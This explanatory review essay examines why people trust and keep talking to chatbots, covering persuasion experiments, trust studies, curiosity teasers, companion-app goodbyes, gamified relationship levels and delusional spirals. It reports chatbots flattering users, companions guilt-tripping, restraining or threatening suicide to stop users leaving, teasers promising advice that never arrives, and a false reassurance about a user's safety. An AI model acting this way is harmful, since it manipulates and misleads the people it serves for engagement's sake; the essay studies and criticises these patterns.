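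The researchers had a language model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features. Flattery in the advisor's opening message predicted successful persuasion, even after they accounted for how the participant had begun. The odds ratio was 2.49, so an advisor with an otherwise 70% chance of success would have about an 85% chance. The researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so it may partly have reflected conversations that were already going the advisor's way. It also can't explain most of the AI's influence, since GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40% on the same questions, and both were very persuasive. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject did not.

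These experiments probably make people look more gullible than they are in ordinary life. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, the questions were puzzles that few people care about, and the advisor was deliberately misleading. All five conversations also took place in one sitting, and the researchers tested the no-feedback condition only on undergraduates.

### One user who can check and one who cannot

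Suppose Dana and her brother Tom each start out 80% sure that a chatbot is good, meaning that it is right nine times in ten. They give a 20% chance to its being poor, meaning that it is right half the time. Dana asks for spreadsheet formulas and checks each total against her receipts. Four in a row are wrong. The chance of that is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 with a good chatbot and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 with a poor one. Her odds were 4 to 1 in the chatbot's favour, and they become:

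4 × 0.0001 / 0.0625 = 0.0064

She should now be less than 1% confident that the chatbot is good.

Tom asks whether an old friend is avoiding him and whether he should bring it up. He also gets four bad answers but never finds out they were bad. Good and poor chatbots look the same to him, so he has no reason to change his 80% confidence that his chatbot is good. He might get a rough signal from how things go with the friend. But friendships depend on much more than one piece of advice, so suppose things go well 60% of the time with a good chatbot and 50% with a poor one. After four bad outcomes, Tom's odds are 4 × (0.4/0.5)⁴ = 1.64, so he should still be 62% confident. It would take 27 bad outcomes in a row to bring his confidence below 1%.

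These sums show why Dana can learn quickly from experience and Tom can learn very little, though nobody does such sums in their head. Many everyday questions are like Tom's. Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice takes a long time to show results, that a job application can fail for many reasons, and that some historical, political and interpersonal questions never get a settled answer.

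Emotional advice is a likely candidate too, but this is an inference, since none of the four experiments tested it. If Tom says nothing and the friendship fades, he can't find out what would have happened if he had spoken up. His immediate feedback is that he feels better, but a wrong answer can comfort him as well as a right one. The five-day DeepMind trial of relationship advice offers some indirect support. Akbulut and colleagues found that the chatbot's competence ratings rose, but they found no change in how appropriate people thought its replies were. Perhaps familiarity made it seem more competent, or perhaps people tried its suggestions between sessions and found that they worked.

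The inference may be wrong, because people know far more about their own friends than about canoes, and in Jones's experiments people who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But the chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel, and Tom can spot a mistake about what he told it more easily than a mistake about what his friend is thinking.

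### Trust over weeks of social and emotional use

Two small studies followed people through this kind of use. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) studied 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 20 to 30 who used Snapchat's My AI chatbot for four weeks in 2024. The participants had little previous experience with it and answered open-ended questions three times.

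Most participants found My AI useful for recipes and ideas, but many didn't trust it with facts because it gave no sources. Their judgements also depended on their expectations. People who used it like a search engine were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot tolerated more imprecision. Over the month, some became more comfortable asking it things and others became more critical, partly because of its errors but also because of adverts and worries about their data. Its friendliness made it easier to talk to, but some found it too friendly, and one called it "a system to stroke one's ego". Nobody reported a strong bond with it. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and the chatbot is now two years old, so the proportions mean little. The study does show that accuracy can be one of several things that affect trust, and that a month of use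 can raise or lower it.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks the participants wrote 92 diary entries and shared 75 transcripts, and afterwards each gave an interview. Eleven said that checking the content had built their trust, for example when a reply matched what a doctor had told them. Seventeen described building trust by learning to shape the replies. "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond," one wrote. Shaping the replies may produce better advice, since the chatbot has more information about the person's situation, or it may just produce more agreeable advice. The user would feel more trust in both cases. Volpato and colleagues warn that familiarity can feel like trust even when the person has never weighed the risks.

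Most participants said they judged the replies for themselves, and about half worried that the chatbot told them what they wanted to hear. The transcripts show that replies can be hard to judge. One participant had cut off an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that none had been found or harassed. It had no such experience, and the participant couldn't check the claim, even though their safety might depend on it.

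Some of these users recalled being sceptical at first about confiding in a "robot". This does not necessarily contradict Jones's finding that trust starts high, because they were recalling their attitude to emotional support, and people can trust a chatbot on physics while thinking it absurd to tell it their troubles. The sample also excluded anyone who had tried a chatbot for emotional support, got bad advice and given up, so the study was bound to find more stories of growing trust than the My AI study did.

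### What happens after a mistake

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) tests whether a friendlier relationship reduces the effect of an error. In a laboratory in Shanghai, 132 students played seven rounds of an investment game, deciding in each round how many of 100 virtual coins to invest. They did this with advice from a chatbot called Tobi, which a research assistant secretly operated. Tobi spoke to half the students as an equal and called them "friend", and it called the other half "master". Rounds four and six produced losses whatever the students did.

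Players invested more with the friendly Tobi from the start, 76 coins in round one against 66 with the servant. After the first loss, their trust ratings fell by 1.5 points out of 10 with the friend and 2.6 with the servant. The researchers conclude that friendship with an AI reduces the damage from a trust violation and helps trust recover. The smaller drop in ratings supports the first claim, but investments fell by a similar amount in both groups, and neither ratings nor investments recovered faster with the friend. The experiment also varied a style of speech for one session, which is very different from a friendship that someone has felt for months. Ratings of the servant may have fallen further partly because players were irritated at being called "master" by a chatbot that had just lost their money.

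Trust also seems to depend on who corrects a chatbot's error. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people made small talk with a chatbot named Drew, which then told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it had corrected itself and 4.8 when something else had. One participant said the correction made Drew seem more honest.

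Although it is reasonable to credit a source for catching its own errors, the extra trust reflected no difference in accuracy, because Drew had made the same error in every group and the experimenters had scripted the correction. Sen and Lee also measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether self-correction preserved trust or outside correction reduced it. An apology that people like may repair trust without improving the next answer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) asked people to compare chatbot apologies. People preferred an empathic one after a biased reply but had no clear preference after a fabricated one.

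### Is the trust earned?

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that much of people's trust in chatbots comes from design. People take fluent writing as a sign of intelligence, respond to expressions of empathy as they would to a person's, and come to expect a chatbot that answers quickly and confidently to be reliable. Typing to a faceless program also feels safe, which encourages them to confide in it. A chatbot can have all of these qualities without being accurate. Gulati and Oliver therefore propose thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople who work for the company that deploys them. They also suggest that openness about errors and data use could reduce trust, because ignorance helps sustain that trust.

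The paper makes an argument without new data, but Jones's experiments fit parts of it. People deferred to the AI before it had any track record, and a fluent case for an answer persuaded far more of them than the answer alone. These results have more innocent explanations, though. Changing your mind because of reasons offered in a conversation is not a bias, even if the reasons later turn out to be false. Most people in Experiment 4 also recognised that their advisor was an AI, so they may have trusted it because other chatbots had been right in the past. The My AI study also counts against the idea that ignorance sustains trust. Nearly all of its participants were unsure what Snapchat did with their data, and many responded by telling the chatbot less.

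A common reply to Gulati and Oliver is that people adjust once they see errors. The qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) takes this view and adapts an earlier model of trust, in which people gradually learn from experience with a chatbot's answers how far to trust it. Trust ratings in the Shanghai game also dropped after each loss and rose again after each gain. Both positions can be right, because design can set the initial level of trust and visible errors can lower it. The practical disagreement is about how often ordinary users see the errors, which nobody has measured over months of real use.

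Trust can also spread from topics where people can check the answers to topics where they can't. Nine of the 24 people in the diary study said they had begun with other uses and gradually moved on to emotional support, some of them by accident. Dana's confidence in the chatbot's advice about her marriage may rest partly on a year of spreadsheets that worked, but those are poor evidence that the chatbot understands her husband.

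## Does curiosity keep people talking?

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot to help with a difficult email to her manager. It gives her a good draft, then adds that there is one phrase managers nearly always react badly to. She was about to close the window, but now she wants to know what the phrase is and whether she has used it.

In 1994, the economist George Loewenstein proposed an information-gap account of this pull, in which people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels like a small deprivation, and they look for the missing information to get rid of the feeling. Not knowing something isn't enough to make people curious. Dana rarely thinks about the many things she doesn't know about managers, but the chatbot's hint draws her attention to one of them and suggests that a single question would settle it. Advertisers use the same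 effect. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which curiosity gaps got more people to click on adverts and helped them remember brands.

A friend who drops a hint usually knows the rest of the story, but a chatbot's language model produces its reply a fragment at a time, so it can write that there is a phrase managers dislike before it has generated one. If Dana asks for the phrase, it will produce something that fits. If the advice was worth having, the chatbot could have included it in the first reply, which would have taken only a few more seconds to read.

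### Goodbyes on companion apps

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation with a chatbot. Some users say goodbye first, which gives the chatbot a chance to reply before they go. The researchers searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with a wellbeing app called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Among the longest conversations, the share passed 50%. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But they searched whole conversations, and longer ones have more chances to contain one of the expressions.

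Next, the researchers audited six companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a preset list, such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

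Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, used none in 200 replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. With Flourish included, the rate would be about 31%.

Only one of the six tactics depends mainly on curiosity. The researchers call it "fear of missing out", and it gives the user something to stay for, such as a selfie the companion has supposedly just taken. It appeared in about 58 of the 1,000 replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. People could reasonably disagree about whether "You're leaving already?" is manipulation, since friends say it too. It is also unclear who is responsible for some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI,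 the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive reply may come from how somebody wrote the character.

### What "one more thing" did

The audit shows what apps do, but not whether it keeps people talking. To test that, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

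| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care…" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Missing out: "…before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
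| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The experiment left out the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3.2%.)

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, and the curiosity message did so by a wide margin. The paper's headline is that such replies increase engagement "by up to 14×". That figure comes from the number of messages:

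(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 = 14.7

This is the increase as a multiple of the neutral group's average. Dividing 3.60 by 0.23 gives a plain ratio of 15.7. For time, the increase is about 5 times the neutral average and the plain ratio is about 6. For words, the figures are 6 and 7. All of these are correct, but the figure for messages is so large mainly because the neutral group sent almost none. Their average of 0.23 means that at least 77% of them sent no messages. The curiosity message kept people for an extra 82 seconds, in which they sent between three and four extra messages averaging about five words each.

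The design guaranteed some of this difference. "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation, but anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to send at least one message to get it. To isolate the effect of withholding information, the researchers would have needed another group in which Jessie said the "one more thing" straight away. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to. People who need to be somewhere else are harder to keep talking, so the effect might be smaller in everyday use.

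### Why people stayed

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie's reply appeared, and how enjoyable they had thought it would be to continue. De Freitas and colleagues put these ratings into a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each feeling. The part that passes through curiosity is a product of two numbers:

effect through curiosity = (rise in curiosity after the message) × (extra time per point of curiosity)

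Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer and wrote more messages and words after the "one more thing" message. Across all five manipulative replies, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort before leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt measurably helped explain the increases. The researchers had partly expected the result for guilt, because 15 minutes is little time to form a relationship with an unfamiliar chatbot.

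The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative goodbye. In 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% the person replied politely. One person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" after their companion described grabbing them by the arm. The coders marked every reply they read to the "one more thing" message as curious, but a typical one was "Sure what is it?", which people say out of courtesy as well as curiosity. The questionnaire measured guilt but not politeness, so the mediation analysis couldn't separate curiosity from politeness.

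A second experiment, with 1,160 people, suggests that curiosity is only a small part of why people stay. It compared the neutral goodbye with the curiosity message after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. After 15 minutes, the message raised curiosity from 52.5 to 67.7 on a 100-point scale, and this increase kept people talking for 6.2 seconds longer. After 5 minutes, the effect through curiosity was 7.3 seconds. If the message kept people for about as long as in the first experiment, the curiosity they reported accounts for less than a tenth of the extra time. People may be bad at rating their own curiosity, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Or most of them may have stayed because it is normal to let someone finish.

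Mediation also can't prove that curiosity caused anyone to stay, because the study randomized which message people saw but not how curious they felt. Someone who liked Jessie, or who was just talkative, might both report more curiosity and stay longer. People also gave their ratings after the conversation, and someone who had just spent two more minutes with a chatbot may have concluded that they must have been curious. Curiosity and enjoyment were also closely correlated (0.74). The comparison of averages is firmer evidence because it relies on random assignment. The message raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points but did not change expected enjoyment, which was 56 to 58 in all four groups, so expecting more fun does not explain why people stayed.

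The length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to the message's effect on time, messages or words. De Freitas and colleagues infer that a curiosity hook doesn't need a relationship to work. That seems right for a first meeting, but the two conversation lengths they compared differed by only ten minutes. After a year of evening chats, Dana might be more willing to hear one more thing from a chatbot she is fond of, or she might have learned that it is rarely worth hearing.

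### A hook with little backlash

If people resented these tactics, companies would have a reason to drop them. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an invented app called Companiona and imagined being the user. They rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued.

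Intention to quit averaged 73.8 after the coercive message about grabbing the user's arm and 70.0 after the needy "I exist solely for you", compared with 45.6 after a neutral goodbye and 43.0 after the curiosity message. The curiosity message's other ratings did not differ clearly from the neutral message's either, except that people rated it as more manipulative. The tactic that kept people talking longest was also the one that did no measurable harm to the company, which De Freitas and colleagues point out makes it especially tempting.

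The comparison made the curiosity message look somewhat better than it should have. The researchers had replaced the kind goodbye from the earlier experiments with "Okay. That's all for now", which is curt enough to put some people off by itself. Participants also read the hook only once, in a fictional app, and never learned whether the "one more thing" it promised was any good. Regular users would find out, and they would see the hook repeatedly.

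### Teasers on general assistants

ChatGPT users have had that experience. In September 2025 Lila Shroff complained in *The Atlantic* about what she called "chatbait". NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* quotes her account of asking a chatbot for headache tips and also getting prodding follow-up questions. After she clicked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram, all 20 messaged her first. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* defines the term as chatbots pushing people to keep talking longer than they intended. Its examples are milder, such as an offer to shorten a summary or turn it into a social media post.

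Those offers irritated many people. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a daily user compares them to "scaffolding left up after the structure is built", but grants that they may help newcomers who don't know what to type next. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that changing a setting and then giving an instruction both failed, but a firmer instruction worked.

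A teaser opens a curiosity gap because it hides what the user would need to know to decide whether they want the answer. An offer to shorten a summary doesn't, because the user already knows what they would get. Most of the endings that people complained about in March 2026 were teasers. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) reported on 11 March that the "Would you like…" questions had stopped, but four days earlier users on Reddit had begun comparing a new sort of ending. According to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, one person had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut, and the reply ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it, especially for that person's type of hair. Another reply offered to "reveal the one life changing hack you might have missed".

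Some users said that the promised information never arrived or didn't exist, as one would expect if the model writes the hook before it has any information to offer. Within two days, people had posted several guides to switching the hooks off. People in the Companiona experiment, by contrast, read only one hook and were indifferent to it. Perhaps curiosity hooks bother people only when repeated, or perhaps people tolerate them from a companion but not from a tool they are using for a quick answer.

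OpenAI did not answer MediaCat's request for comment, but its *Model Release Notes* for 16 March 2026 announce an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The notes give no figures for the reduction, list no further change to the teasers through August, and don't explain where the teasers came from. MediaCat links them to GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March, but the model OpenAI corrected was GPT-5.3 Instant. That model had received an update on 3 March, intended partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation. The 3 March update may have caused the teasers, though the dates are the only evidence for that.

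When ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks in August 2025, OpenAI said it measures success by return visits, not session length (9to5Mac, 2025). By that measure, a teaser that prolongs a conversation helps the company only if it also brings the person back. Return visits are still a form of engagement, though, and a company can pursue them with hooks as well as good answers, so OpenAI's stated goal doesn't rule out using teasers to increase engagement.

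None of this shows that teasers keep ChatGPT users talking. The complaints come from people who noticed the teasers and disliked them. People who typed "yes, tell me" and carried on had little reason to post about it. A company could test this by switching the teasers off for a random half of its users and comparing how long both halves stay and how soon they return.

### Questions that help the user think

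It would be a mistake to conclude that a chatbot should never end on a question. If Dana says that her husband has stopped listening to her, "When did you first notice that?" may be more useful than five paragraphs of advice. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, tried to separate questions like this from the rest. They sorted the questions in four public collections of conversations into three groups:

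- Curious questions ask for a missing piece of understanding, a cause, another possibility, the user's own assumptions, someone else's point of view, or what would happen if things were different. "What assumptions are you making?" is one.
- Ordinary questions clarify a request, settle a practical detail such as the format, or keep the conversation going. "Would you like me to continue?" is one of those that keep it going, which the researchers call "engagement maintenance".
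- Problematic questions pry into private matters or steer the user towards an answer.

Only 17% to 28% of the questions were curious, depending on the collection. In WildChat, a large set of logs, engagement maintenance was among the most common kinds of ordinary question. A language model sorted the questions, and human checkers agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a question was curious. The conversations come from older models, so the shares may be different now. The scheme would also class "Do you want me to reveal the one life changing hack" as engagement maintenance, along with a harmless offer to continue. It covers only questions, so it would miss the wolf-cut teaser, which was a statement.

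A curious question also opens a gap, but the gap is in the user's own thinking. If the chatbot asks Dana how her husband would describe the argument, she has to consider something new that the chatbot can't supply, and she can think about it even if she closes the window. If it tells her instead that there is one thing couples in her situation always overlook, she has to keep talking to learn what that is, although the chatbot could have told her in the same sentence.

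Borah and colleagues found that users' next messages tended to be richer after a curious question than after an ordinary one. In WildChat, they were about 11 words longer, and the share that a language model judged to show curiosity was 12 percentage points higher. The researchers compared similar conversations but did not assign the questions at random, so the difference may arise because users who are already deep in a subject draw better questions. It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. The researchers followed a set of conversations over five further messages, and users who had been asked a curious question showed less curiosity than the comparison group for the first three. They showed more only at the fifth, by 1.4 points.

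Fifty participants also compared three replies to the same message: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious one. They mostly preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but more often said the curious question would make them keep thinking. They were most open to questions when the message was about a dilemma, a creative project or how to frame research. In the logs, though, chatbots asked curious questions less consistently about personal decisions than about academic topics.

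The researchers then set a stricter test, counting a question as useful if most raters said that it made them curious, that a follow-up was appropriate, and that it was neither annoying nor unsafe. Of 93 questions, 18 passed, 39 failed, and raters disagreed too much about the other 36. The sample deliberately included messages for which a direct answer was probably enough, so 18 in 93 is not an estimate of how often chatbots should ask questions. The result does show that a question can make someone curious without helping them, which a company would miss if it trained a chatbot only to get longer replies. Borah and colleagues warn against using their work that way.

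### Companions that keep asking

Some questions keep people talking without withholding any information. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions ran on general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as well as on companion apps. Participants described "endless coaxing", the researchers' term for companions ending nearly every message with a question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and later that talking to her had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but she asked whether the feeling was a soft warmth or just relief, and added that she had all the time in the world for him. Another companion asked its user, who was leaving for school, to tell it that night how everything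 had gone.

In these exchanges the chatbot presents itself as curious about the user, which makes the user feel interesting. That is probably a stronger draw for a lonely person than a secret about haircuts. It is also harder to object to, because good friends ask how things went. But Chen and Hiniker argue that loving partners don't end every turn with a question, and that they leave each other room for a life outside the relationship.

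Other companions said something worrying and left the user to ask about it. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what it meant, and the conversation moved from his exams to the feelings it described. A woman who had decided to delete her app after her own exams said that her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". The worst case was a character that threatened suicide when its user tried to break up with it. A user had based it on a mentally ill character in a novel, so it doesn't represent companions in general, but nothing on the platform stopped it from making the threat.

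Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to make them act in the product's interest. Their interviews are better evidence of what the companions did than of whether companies designed them to do it. Interviews with sixteen people, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how common the coaxing is, and without a comparison group they can't show how much longer it kept anyone talking. One participant did describe a direct link to revenue. She said her companion would get angry during arguments and block her, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay to continue.

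## Do a sense of progress and past investment deepen reliance?

A hint at the end of a reply may keep Dana talking for another minute or two, but it is a poor explanation for a year of evening conversations. She may also come back because she feels she is making progress, or because she has invested so much in the chatbot that leaving would feel like a waste. People often confuse these two reasons, although either can exist without the other. A new user who gets a free head start has made progress without investing anything, while someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year has invested a lot, perhaps without getting any closer to a goal.

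### Rats, coffee and free stamps

In the 1930s, the psychologist Clark Hull found that rats ran faster as they got closer to food at the end of a straight alley, a pattern known as the goal-gradient effect. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for it among customers of a university café who got a free coffee after buying ten. Each purchase earned a stamp with a hidden serial number, so the researchers could work out when each coffee was bought.

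Across 949 completed coffee loyalty cards, the time between purchases fell by 20%, or 0.7 days, from the first gap to the last. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, and would have taken 29.4 if customers had kept to their initial pace. After earning the free coffee, they slowed down, then sped up again as they approached the next one. A growing coffee habit would not produce that slowdown. The same pattern appeared on a website where people rated songs in return for gift certificates. As they got closer to the reward, they visited more often, rated more songs per visit and were less likely to give up.

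The researchers also tested what happens when the progress is an illusion. Some customers got the ordinary card with ten spaces, and others got a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped. Everyone still had to buy ten coffees. Columbia Business School gives the median completion times as 15 days for the ordinary card and 10 for the card with the head start. This is often called the endowed-progress effect. Kivetz and colleagues explain it by assuming that people judge distance as a share of the whole journey:

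distance = (stamps required − stamps collected) / stamps required

The ordinary card starts with 10 of 10 stamps still to earn (10/10 = 1), while the card with two free stamps starts with 10 of 12 (10/12 = 0.83), so its goal seems closer from the start. Customers had paid nothing for the free stamps, so the effect is hard to attribute to investment. In further experiments, the researchers ruled out sunk cost, the feeling that you must carry on to avoid wasting what you have already spent.

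### Levels and daily rewards in companion apps

Several companion apps have features that resemble the coffee card. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a study led from Trinity College Dublin, examined five popular apps using new accounts opened in November 2025. The researchers followed a script through sign-up and the free and paid features, then checked how each app behaved after 4 and 25 hours without use. Two people independently annotated the recordings of each app's main features.

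| App | Levels for the relationship | In-app currency for opening the app each day | Other incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | Shop items for the character |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | Leaderboards, slot-machine games, currency for turning on notifications |
| Paradot | Yes, with "relationship points" | Yes | Currency for turning on notifications and inviting friends |
| HiWaifu | No | No | Currency for trying features and inviting friends |
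| Nomi | No | No | Nudges to return regularly |

On the first three apps, certain actions raise the user's level with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy", much as a full coffee card earns a free coffee. But a coffee card shows customers exactly how many purchases remain, whereas on Paradot the level sometimes rose suddenly and without explanation. People can't speed up as they near a goal unless they know how close it is. Daily rewards, by contrast, are given for turning up, however far the user is from a goal. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so users who came to collect it were likely to see the prices too.

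The audit shows what the apps offer new users, but it didn't test how anyone responds. The annotators also disagreed about whether it is manipulative to tie features to a user's level, which is standard practice in games. If relationship levels create a goal gradient, people should send more messages just before reaching a level and fewer just after. The companies have the records to check this. In the 21-day trial, word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion, which is a hint that game features might keep some people coming back even if they care little about the character.

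### On the verge of a discovery

A conversation with ChatGPT can create a sense of progress even though the app has no relationship levels. Dana may feel that one more evening of conversation would let her finally understand her marriage. In extreme cases, people come to believe that they and the chatbot are about to transform physics.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories. One believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another became convinced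 that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and kept adding theories while the chatbot likened this person to geniuses. One of the 19, who believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots say, such as a user expressing romantic interest, a chatbot claiming or implying that it is sentient, and a chatbot attributing "grand significance" to the user or the conversation. They gave each message and the three before it to a Google language model, which rated how well each code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. Three people then independently checked each of 560 messages, and the model's labels agreed with the majority's 77.9% of the time.

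To see which messages went with long conversations, Moore and colleagues ran a separate regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × code present + b₂ × fraction of conversation completed + error

The coefficient b₁ compares messages with and without a given code at the same relative point in a conversation. If b₁ is 0.69, the remaining conversation is about twice as long when the code is present, because e^0.69 ≈ 2. Romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot predicted a remaining conversation more than twice as long, and a chatbot's claim of sentience predicted one more than 50% longer. Grand significance was also among the seven codes with the largest positive effects.

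These figures seem to show that such messages keep people talking, but the regression can't establish that. The number of messages remaining is simply:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed)

Once the fraction of the conversation completed is held fixed, a difference in remaining length is just a difference in total length. At the halfway point, for example, a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left and a 20-message conversation has 10. Suppose that declarations of love had no effect on how long people stayed, but rarely came up before the hundredth message. Nearly every conversation that contained one would be long, so the regression would produce a large coefficient. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it, but they also write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which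 goes beyond their evidence.

The sample is also unusual. Three of the 19 people supplied 57% of the messages. The researchers left out records with no sign of delusions, so they cannot say whether the same pattern would appear when, for instance, a novelist spends weeks drafting a love story.

The code most relevant to progress is grand significance, and it is one of the least reliable. A majority of human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages that the model had flagged for it. The raters also hardly agreed with each other, with a score of 0.17, where 0 is chance. The model did far better on the chatbot's romantic interest (0.90) and claims of sentience (0.89), but those codes are more relevant to the bond than to progress. None of the 28 codes records whether the user felt close to a discovery.

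A sense of progress could still plausibly contribute to these spirals. Customers with a loyalty card buy coffee less often once they have had their free one, but someone working on a theory of everything has no fixed endpoint, and may have little except the chatbot's praise to judge how close they are. If the praise continues, the breakthrough can seem near for months. To test this, researchers would have to ask people during the spiral how close they felt, or vary the praise at random, which would be unethical with anyone vulnerable to delusions.

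### What Dana would lose by leaving

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed the investment model around 1980 to explain why people stay in relationships, including unhappy ones. In simplified form:

commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investment

Satisfaction is how rewarding the relationship is. Alternatives include other partners, friends and being alone. Investment is everything tied to the relationship that a person would lose, or that would lose its value, if it ended. The model can explain why someone stays with a partner who makes them miserable if they have no better alternative and fifteen years of shared life to lose.

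Dana's investment consists of the hours she has spent, what she has confided, the chatbot's memory of it, and the work of adjusting how it talks to her. The hours are gone whether she stays or leaves, so staying for their sake would be a sunk-cost fallacy. The memory is useful and a new chatbot would start without it, so staying to keep it can be sensible, just as people keep a doctor who knows their history. In the investment model, both increase commitment, and a researcher who only sees that Dana has stayed can't tell whether she stayed for the hours or the memory.

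Some stored memories can't be replaced. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One had a chatbot that remembered its interactions with a loved one the participant had since lost, and found it comforting when the chatbot mentioned them. Another explained their companion's value by saying, "It's built on what I taught it."

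Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick applied the investment model to Replika users. *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports that they surveyed 29 people aged 16 to 72 who considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and looked for recurring themes in their answers to open-ended questions. Some people had married their Replika in role-play, and one woman was "pregnant". According to The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies*, the researchers interpreted such events as investments in the model's sense. Participants also talked about alternatives. One woman said her Replika made her feel wanted in a way her former partners hadn't, and others turned to theirs while a human partner was distant. Some had "trained" their chatbot into an ideal partner through repeated conversation.

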